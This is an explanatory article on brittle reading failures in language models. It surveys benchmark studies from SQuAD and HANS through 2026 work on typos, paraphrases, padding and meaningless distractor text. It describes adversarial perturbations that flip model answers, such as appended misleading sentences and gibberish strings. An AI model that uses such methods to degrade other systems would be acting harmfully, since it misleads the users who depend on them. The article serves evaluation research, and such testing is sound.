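# Brittle failures of reading and language understanding in AI systems, and why they matter in deployment

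## What counts as a misreading, and how early systems misread

Brittle reading failures are errors in which an AI system that scores well on reading tests misreports a plain text, or changes its answer when something irrelevant in the text changes. Much of the early evidence dates from 2017 to 2019. These errors matter in practice because organizations use such systems to deal with the public. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn't have the common sense to understand human language* noted that chatbots built on language models had become the interface for many financial institutions, health-care providers and government agencies.

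A language model is a system trained to predict text by assigning probabilities to the words that could fill a gap or come next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To test its reading, researchers give it a passage and a question and compare its answer with people's answers. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes a short text on meteorology which says that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the expected answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the phrase and understand that "under" indicates a cause, not a place.

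A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with known answers, used to compare systems. A system's aggregate accuracy is the share of the questions it answers correctly. This figure does not show which questions the system missed or how it arrived at its correct answers.

A misreading is an output that conflicts with, or ignores, what the text given to the system says or plainly implies. For example, a hospital letter might tell a patient to stop taking a blood thinner on Monday, while the system's summary says to continue taking it. A fabrication is an output that invents a fact or a source, as when a lawyer asks for precedents and the system supplies a judgment that no court ever gave. This isn't a misreading, because the system had no text to misread. Anyone with the hospital letter can catch the first error by comparing it with the summary, but catching the second requires searching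 outside the conversation.

A system is brittle when it is correct on one version of a task and wrong on another that a competent reader would find equally easy. Researchers look for brittleness with perturbations, which are controlled changes to a test text, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an added sentence. A common suspected cause of brittleness is a shortcut, a surface feature, such as shared words, that often predicts the right answer even when the system doesn't understand the text. If the feature still predicts the answers in the test questions, a system that relies on it can score as well as one that understands the text.

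Concern about brittle reading failures rests on three claims: that they occur in systems with good scores, that they differ from the mistakes human readers make, and that they matter in deployment. Each claim needs its own evidence. A system could misread exactly the sentences that people misread, and existing habits of checking might then be enough. A strange failure found in a laboratory might also never occur with a real document.

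### SQuAD and the headlines of 2018

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is the central benchmark in this early history. Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 articles from the most prominent pages of English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. They paid online crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in it, which produced 107,785 questions. The instructions urged workers to phrase questions in their own words, and the interface disabled copying from the paragraph. Every answer is a run of words in the passage, so a system only has to choose where the answer starts and ends.

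Two measures score the choice. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match one of the reference answers exactly, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *p* is the share of the system's words that occur in the reference answer, and *r* is the share of the reference answer's words that the system included, then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). For example, suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, two of the system's four words match, so *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1. The F1 score is 0.67, and the exact match score is zero.

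That example comes from the human answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected to estimate human performance. They gathered at least three answers to each test question and scored the second against the others. On the first version of the test, this gave 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1. Most mismatches were over how much of a phrase to include, not what the passage meant.

In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft each passed the human exact-match figure, which by then stood at 82.304. Alibaba's system scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, according to a Bloomberg report published in Fortune as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba's margin was about one question in 700. Newsweek announced that robots could now read better than humans, "Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk", and CNN ran a milder version of the headline. *Six questions to ask yourself when reading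 about AI*, written by two AI scientists for Quartz, said both had wildly oversold minor progress.

The human score on SQuAD was a poor measure of human ability. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) calculated that crowdworkers had about 24 seconds for each answer and were paid about six cents for it. It also found a question on which the human score fell because one worker gave "Edinburgh" as the home of the Scottish Parliament while two others gave the Parliament building. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing specialist at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge (2018) that the human evaluation was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, not human abilities. The score also depends on how it is measured. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different procedure and reported a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, compared with the 90.5 that SQuAD's makers had measured on their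 development questions. Exact match, the measure used in the headlines, also penalized people most for trimming a phrase differently. On F1, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists the human score as 91.221.

SQuAD's makers did not claim that the winning systems understood the passages. Percy Liang, one of them, told The Verge that a system could handle a question about someone's birth by spotting the word "when" and looking for dates in the passage. He had already helped to show how easy it was to break such shortcuts.

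### Distracting sentences

Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had added one misleading but harmless sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage, from the article on Super Bowl 50, says that John Elway "led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38". The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A strong system of the day, BiDAF, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then appended this:

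> Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

The new sentence concerns another man, another number and another game, and the answer to the question remains Elway. BiDAF switched to "Jeff Dean".

A mostly automatic procedure produced such sentences in bulk. It replaced the question's nouns and adjectives with opposites and its names and numbers with similar ones, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picked a fake answer of the right grammatical type, here "Central Park", and used about 50 rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers repaired the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. In the main version of the experiment, the procedure tried each remaining sentence on the system and kept the one that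 lowered its score the most.

Jia and Liang tested this on sixteen published systems, using 1,000 SQuAD questions. Every system did worse, and average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When they added ten-word strings of gibberish, chosen by repeatedly testing candidates on the system, the average for four systems fell to 6.7.

The figure of 36.4 overstates the gap between systems and people because it comes from testing several added sentences and and keeping the worst result. People's scores also fell under this treatment, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because several attempts gave them more chances to slip. Jia and Liang therefore ran a gentler version with a single random sentence per passage. The human score fell only to 89.2, while the sixteen systems still averaged about 47. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) later reported that people did just as well as before, which slightly overstates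 their performance, but the contrast with the systems is real. Systems and people also made different kinds of errors. When the added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four systems that Jia and Liang analyzed closely took their wrong answer from that sentence 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for people.

Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability. The reading systems treated a sentence about a different quarterback in a different game as equivalent to the one that answered the question, because the two shared many words. The systems did better when the question repeated a string of words from the passage, which is consistent with their relying mostly on matching words. Image classifiers of the period had the opposite problem, since invisible noise changed their output.

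Retraining helped little once the distracting sentences changed. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with the same kind of added sentence, and its F1 on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained system scored 39.2, barely above the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few stock wrong answers.

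### Answers without the premise

Altering the passages exposed SQuAD's weakness. In a related task, natural language inference, researchers found that a system could do well without seeing half of the text. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or might be true or false given the premise (neutral). To create the two main benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

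In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It never saw the premises, so in principle it had nothing to infer from. On SNLI it chose the right label 67.0 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 34.3 percent of the time. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

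The workers who wrote the hypotheses left patterns in them that hinted at the label. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or described someone sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. To write something that followed from the premise, they made it vaguer. Some of this came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the finished data. Length also hinted at the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

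None of this proves that the leading systems used the traces. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy questions, which the premise-blind classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three systems, DIIN, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. On one MultiNLI test set, the scores were 87.6 and 64.1 percent. The drop suggests that the systems relied on the cues, though questions without them may also be harder for other reasons. The scores on the hard questions were still far above guessing on a three-way choice, so the systems were using some information from the premise.

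The problem extended beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports Poliak and colleagues' finding that a hypothesis-only system beat majority guessing on six of ten inference datasets. Deleting the easy questions is not a simple fix. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in the other two classes and starts to signal those.

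### Word overlap

A system that does use the premise can still use it badly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference systems relied on a crude rule, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it.

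McCoy and colleagues wrote a test, HANS, in which the overlap rule gives the wrong answer in half of the cases. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, with words chosen so that no pair was implausible in itself. It covers the general overlap rule and two narrower versions: that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and that it entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, which Google had introduced in 2018. BERT had first learned to fill in missing words in a very large body of text and was then trained further on the inference examples. It scored 84 percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, where guessing would give 50 percent, it scored as follows.

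| Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

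BERT's accuracy on some templates was zero. For example, it always labeled "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer." Other experiments had found that BERT tracks subjects and verbs well, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that it probably had the grammatical information and that the training examples had not shown how it bears on inference.

People also found HANS harder than the ordinary test. Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent, even after more than half of them were excluded for failing simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97 percent. But the crowdworkers were about as accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75 percent) as when it did not (77 percent), so the overlap rule was not what misled them.

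Further training reduced this failure more than the one in SQuAD. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8 percent of its original size, and BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent in every category. The gain carried over only partly to constructions they had held out of training. On an outside set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") where the rule gives the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 28 to 73 percent on short sentences but only from 26 to 33 percent on long ones.

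### Arguments

In an early result, BERT did surprisingly well on a test that seemed to need knowledge of the world. Each item of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system must pick between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the claim, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which undermines it. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task twenty times. The best run reached 77 percent, three points below the average for people without training in the task, and the median run reached 71 percent.

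Niven and Kao looked for words that hinted at the correct answer. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. With two options, a model can benefit from any word whose productivity is above 50 percent. For "not", coverage was 64 percent and productivity 61 percent. On the test items alone, its productivity was 52 percent, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself, but it was one cue among many.

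They then withheld the claim and the reason, so there was no argument to complete. With only the two warrants, BERT still reached 71 percent in its best run. Adding back the reason raised the score by 4 points and adding back the claim raised it by 2, which Niven and Kao took to account for BERT's full 77 percent. This is suggestive at most, since it combines the best results from separate sets of runs. Their next experiment provided much stronger evidence. They made a second copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer reversed. In the altered Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the warrant about redirection becomes the right choice. Each pair of warrants now occurs twice with opposite answers, so a system that ignores the claim can do no better than 50 percent over the whole set. BERT's median score was 50 percent, and its best was 53.

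Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for the model they trained on only 1,210 examples, but a model with different or more training would not necessarily fail.

### What later systems fixed

Scores on the original tests kept rising. When Sam Bowman of New York University and his collaborators put together GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, in April 2018, the best systems scored no higher than 69 out of 100. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* reports that BERT scored 80.5 six months later. SQuAD's makers responded to criticism with a second version that included questions the passage does not answer, so that systems could no longer succeed by picking the most likely-looking date or name. *Question Answering Survey* (2021) puts the number of these questions at 53,775. On the original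 kind of question, systems went on to make almost half as many errors as human readers, according to Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I*.

Exposure to large amounts of text also seems to have weakened the crudest shortcuts. BERT, the only system in McCoy and colleagues' test with that exposure, scored only 16 percent on reversed sentences and similar cases, but the three others scored 1 or 2 percent. McCoy and colleagues could not say whether the extra text or the model's design explained the difference.

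The scores in these studies describe systems from 2016 to 2019, not current ones. Those systems were small by today's standards, and none wrote out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do. Each learned its task from the benchmark's own training questions and so picked up the habits of a few thousand crowdworkers. A current language model learns from a far wider range of text and takes its task from instructions, so it has much less opportunity to learn that "not" predicts the answer in one dataset. Rerunning the old tests would not settle how well it reads, because HANS and the altered SQuAD passages have been public for years and may well be in its training data.

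## Experiments that reword a text without changing its meaning

Rewording old, public test questions is one way to get fresh ones. If two versions of a question mean the same thing, a system that answers one correctly should answer the other correctly too. A prediction flip occurs when a change to the input that should not matter turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes this instability from plain failure, because the system's ordinary score can look adequate. The survey cites work in which models gave contradictory moral judgments after slight changes to a question.

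Several things can spoil a rewording test. The new wording may change the meaning, so a different answer may be correct. It may also keep the meaning but make the question harder to read, as heavy misspelling does, or easier, as tidying up a clumsy sentence does. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question even when the wording stays the same. Software usually has to find the answer in the model's output, and it may fail if the rewording changes the output's format, even when the model has understood the question.

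### Typos, spacing and paraphrase

Early experiments of this kind often changed the layout of the prompt, the text a user gives a model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found significant effects from changing capital letters, spaces or separators. Most studies that altered prompts used fairly small models, and people commonly assumed that larger ones would not have this problem.

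Romanou and colleagues tested that assumption on OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six downloadable Llama and Qwen models. They ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. The prompt allowed written reasoning before the answer but didn't require it. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. Most of these test knowledge or calculation more than reading, so a lower score on a reworded question can mean that the model misread it or could no longer retrieve or work out the answer.

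The perturbations fall into four groups. Word-level changes damage the question's spelling or spacing, or delete common short words such as "of". Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the last group, GPT-4o rewrote the question by changing its vocabulary, by changing its sentence structure, or freely. The average percentage scores across the six benchmarks were as follows.

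| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.64 | 73.97 |
| Typos | 74.36 | 64.65 |
| Common short words deleted | 74.08 | 65.63 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 72.15 | 69.47 |
| Words merged | 76.72 | 70.19 |
| Words split | 76.74 | 70.42 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 78.45 | 70.29 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 76.77 | 73.20 |
| Spaces at both ends | 80.10 | 74.80 |
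| Line breaks at both ends | 79.64 | 73.86 |
| Persona added | 77.68 | 69.96 |
| Emotional phrase added | 78.05 | 69.90 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | 77.08 | 69.22 |
| Paraphrase, different vocabulary | 78.56 | 69.14 |
| Paraphrase, different sentence structure | 78.26 | 68.31 |
| Free paraphrase | 78.71 | 69.42 |

Paraphrasing changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point. Spaces around punctuation made almost no difference, and blank padding coincided with slightly higher scores. Only three changes lowered its score by more than two points: typos (4.28), deleted short words (4.56) and runs of spaces (6.49). All three were severe. The typo generator had a 50 percent chance of altering each word, and the spacing program broke words apart by inserting up to ten spaces after about one character in ten. Few users write like that, though text extracted from a badly scanned document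 can look similar.

GPT-5 lost more, dropping 9.32 points with typos and between 3.5 and 5.7 points with almost every other change except padding. Surprisingly, adding a persona, paraphrasing and putting spaces around punctuation all lowered its score by about the same amount. These losses may have a common cause other than the wording, but one run per version can't show whether they do. The losses also varied widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the 95 percent interval for the loss from paraphrasing ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. These results don't show how GPT-5 behaves with its full reasoning turned on. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

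The downloadable models were much more sensitive to padding than the commercial ones. Putting quotation marks at both ends of the question cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested, from 43.48 to 21.87 percent. Qwen3 8B fell from 78.50 to 62.03, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B fell from 66.41 to 59.76. Each commercial model lost less than two points. Small models can also be very sensitive to changes in the answer options. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues changed the length of the options, and the MMLU score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B varied between 36 and 89.

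Such differences matter to anyone choosing a model by its test score, because a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63 percent of cases. Perturbations can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied them in pairs to Qwen3 8B, some pairs lowered its MMLU accuracy by up to about 45 percent.

Romanou and colleagues checked whether the questions kept their meaning after the four changes most likely to damage it: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5, this time using medium reasoning, judged 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost information needed for the answer. For example, splitting "greater than" could break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" could make a quantity ambiguous. Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the correct answers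 stayed the same, but it doesn't show whether the questions stayed as easy to read or whether people would lose as many points on them.

The paraphrase results have a different weakness. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have standardized the language when paraphrasing, which would have made some questions easier. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore stable on tidy, machine-written paraphrases, but may be less stable on text that people reword themselves, such as messages from patients.

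Some of the largest drops happened because models copied damaged spelling into their code, not because they misread the task. On HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model completes a short computer program, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.56 to 1.83 percent. The models wrote `numbe r` for `number`, and the programs would not run even where the intended logic was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same changes lowered Llama's score by only about three points.

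### How much of the variation comes from wording

An average score can hide changes in a model's individual answers. If typos turn ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model answered different versions of the same question.

Let *p* be the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. The variance of *p* across questions measures how much they differ in difficulty for that model. Across the versions of a single question, the variance of right and wrong answers is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and peaks at 0.25 if the model is right half the time. The total variance is the variance of *p* across questions plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The brittleness score is that average divided by the total variance.

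Suppose a test has two questions, and a model answers every version of one correctly but only half the versions of the other. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent. The variance between the questions is 0.0625, and the variance within questions averages (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.125. The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance, which is 0.125/0.1875, or two-thirds, despite the model's fairly good accuracy.

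Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These figures are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation in the output. Harsher perturbations would also raise the figures automatically. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they don't mean that a quarter of a commercial model's errors come from wording.

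Asking for written reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy lost when questions were altered. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, deleted words and runs of spaces, with and without an instruction to work step by step. Without the instruction, accuracy fell from 92.00 percent on the original questions to 89.21 percent on the altered ones, a loss of 2.79 points. With the instruction, it fell from 93.02 to 90.64 percent, a loss of 2.38 points, which is about a seventh smaller. GPT-5, used as a judge, also scored the written reasoning lower when the question was altered.

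Accuracy is much higher here than in the table above. This analysis pooled all the questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight, and left out questions for which software could not find an answer in the output. Accuracy also falls less than in the table, so part of the drop there may come from missing answers or from the smaller benchmarks.

### One problem with different numbers

Telling an ordinary language model to work step by step is a weaker intervention than training a model to reason before it answers. The problems in *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) can be used to compare the two kinds of model. The study kept the structure of a simple problem fixed and changed the numbers. This isn't strictly a rewording, since the correct answer changes with the numbers. But the method of solving the problem stays the same, so a system that understands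 it should succeed about equally often on every version.

The basic problem gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters, followed by the question "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" In one version, Alice has four sisters and one brother. Her brother has the same four sisters plus Alice, so the answer is five. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 got this right in almost none of 60 attempts. The models' most common answer was four, which leaves Alice out. In another version, Alice has one sister and four brothers, so the answer is two, and GPT-4 was right almost every time.

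The failure was widespread among the models of early 2024. GPT-4o was right 65 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 percent, averaged over four versions and three styles of instruction. Most of the others scored below 20 percent. Telling the models to think carefully and check their work did not stop their accuracy from varying widely between versions.

Nezhurina and colleagues used control questions to find out what was going wrong. They kept the description of the family and asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Most models answered these correctly nearly every time, whatever the numbers. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, the number of Alice's sisters plus one, so the models could do the sum and identify Alice as a girl. On the original question, they often failed to count Alice among her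 brother's sisters, although the text plainly implies that she is one.

Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores, even though the word "she" already implied it, but scores still varied widely between versions. GPT-4o still scored close to 100 percent on two of the four versions and far lower on the other two. The versions differ both in their numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first. Order alone doesn't explain the pattern, since one of the versions GPT-4o did well on began with the brothers and the other with the sisters.

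Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, seemed to have solved it. It was right every time on three of the four versions, and replacing Alice with a boy named Bob made no difference. Nezhurina and colleagues then gave it an unpublished variant in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, the text gives the number of Alice's sisters and Bob's brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. Claude's accuracy dropped sharply and again depended on the numbers. They suspected that Claude had been trained on the original problem or something like it. To test whether such training could cause this pattern, they trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near-perfect on most versions of that problem, but it still did poorly on the variant. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove what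 happened with Claude.

Reasoning models did better, though not uniformly. OpenAI's o1-preview was almost always right on the original problem, the brother-and-sister variant, and a harder problem that asks how many cousins Alice has on both sides of the family. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20 percent on the cousin problem. The smaller o1-mini did somewhat worse than o1-preview on the original problem and scored close to zero on the cousin problem.

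Nezhurina and colleagues did find a problem on which o1-preview's accuracy varied between versions. The task is to work out how many female colleagues Matilda has, given two groups of colleagues in which she is the only shared member. Only one number changes between versions, yet o1-preview was right less than 60 percent of the time on one and more than 80 percent on another. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4's swing from almost never being right to almost always being right. The study made at least 30 attempts per version, and with only 30, chance could account for much of the gap between the best and worst of six versions.

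*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), the journal version of this work, reports that reasoning models clearly outperform earlier models but that their performance still fluctuates strongly. The affected models include DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. Both belong to the first wave of reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

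### Answers tied to sentence patterns

One possible reason models are sensitive to wording is that they learn to associate a type of sentence with a topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. A model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?", and it still answered "France" when they replaced every word except "Paris" with an unrelated word of the same grammatical type, giving "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The new question has no correct answer, and a person asked to guess might also say "France", so this isn't exactly an error. But the model may have been responding more to the name and the sentence pattern than to the question.

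To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 21,600 statements. Each statement linked two names, such as a place and its country. Every type of fact had its own sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech), and the wording gave no hint of which type it was. A country statement said only that the first name had "a fundamental association" with the second. The models then had to complete pairs of names, either in the pattern used for that type of fact or in one from another type. The version of the 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions completed the following percentages correctly.

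| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Words of opposite meaning | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same grammatical type | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

Words with the opposite meaning worked as well as synonyms in the usual pattern. Borrowing a pattern from another subject cut accuracy by more than half, even though the names were the same and the wording was still neutral. If the model had only memorized which names go together, changing the pattern would have made little difference. The drop was about as large in the 13-billion-parameter model as in the smallest. Larger models did handle paraphrases in the usual subject better, with accuracy rising from 53 percent in the smallest model to 84 percent in the largest.

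The result for random words doesn't fit the Paris example. Across the three instruction-trained models, accuracy on nonsense prompts was only 13 to 24 percent, so the sentence pattern alone was not enough to produce the answer. The experiment is strong evidence that these models can ignore a reversal of meaning in a familiar pattern, but much weaker evidence that they answer nonsense. The link between pattern and subject was also created deliberately for the experiment, and it may be weaker in ordinary training text, which is more varied.

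Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. In one test, the models classified short messages as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69 percent of the time with patterns they classed as familiar and 36 percent of the time with the others. OLMo 2 7B, whose training data included this dataset, scored 85 and 48 percent.

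These gaps are hard to interpret because Shaib and colleagues classed a pattern as familiar for a given message if the model had already answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. An instruction that failed in its original wording will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the first failure, so the sorting itself produces some of the gap. Shaib and colleagues also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick speculative, because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models.

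## Experiments that surround a text with other text

A deployed language model seldom receives a question on its own. A coding assistant may go through long source files and error logs before changing a line. A research assistant may have to answer from mostly irrelevant search results, and a chatbot replies to the latest message with the earlier ones still in its input. A competent reader would use the relevant text, wherever it appears, and ignore the rest. To test whether models can do this, researchers keep the question the same and change the text around it.

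### Meaningless text before the question

The sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages in 2017 resembled the question, so a system could mistake them for the answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) instead added meaningless text that could not be mistaken for an answer. They generated 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, such as "wzkco" and "grfogdm", and filtered out any that were common in English. They combined these pseudo-words into ten passages, each 10,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) or about 21,000 characters long. They put the passage in a separate message before the question.

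The questions came from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge and problem solving, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions that need a written answer, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers. Zhang and colleagues used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times after pseudo-words, twice after each passage. Six models ran without reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they ran at their lowest setting.

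The pseudo-words had little effect on the average accuracy of the strongest models. GPT-5.5's average changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. But accuracy fell sharply on some questions and rose on others, and these changes largely canceled out.

For each question, let *a* be the probability that the model answers correctly without the extra text, and *b* the average probability that it answers correctly with the extra text. The change is *d* = *b* − *a*, and the average of *d* over all questions is the change in aggregate accuracy. Instability is the average of |*d*|, which ignores the direction of the change. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss, −*d*, among the questions with the lowest values of *d*. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest tenth.

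Suppose a test has four questions, and the model's accuracy on them changes by +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The average change is zero, so aggregate accuracy stays the same. Instability is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.25. The worst quarter of the test is a single question, which loses 0.5. If the model always got that question right before, it now gets it right half the time.

Random variation in a model's answers tends to push both measures above zero even if the pseudo-words have no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by simulating the experiment 1,000 times, using only answers from the runs without pseudo-words, and subtracted the average result. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the worst tenth of questions lost 36.8 points, or 26.2 after subtracting the 10.6 points that the simulation produced from noise alone. As a check, they picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured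 its loss with the other half, which gave a similar loss of 29.0 points. The corrected results for MMLU-Pro are below, in percentage points except for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
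| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

For GPT-5.5, a loss of 10 points on the worst tenth of the questions amounts to about one right answer in every 100 questions. For Mistral Large 3, the loss on the worst tenth amounts to nearly five. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models without reasoning, and its worst-tail degradation never exceeded 12.2 on the other benchmarks. Mistral Large 3 lost more than 50 points on the worst tenth of both GPQA and SimpleQA. Some averages also moved, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 on GPQA, although the added text contained no information. Low instability can also reflect a low starting score. GPT-4.1 looked stable on Humanity's Last Exam,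 but it answered only 3.8 percent of the questions correctly to begin with, so its score could not fall much.

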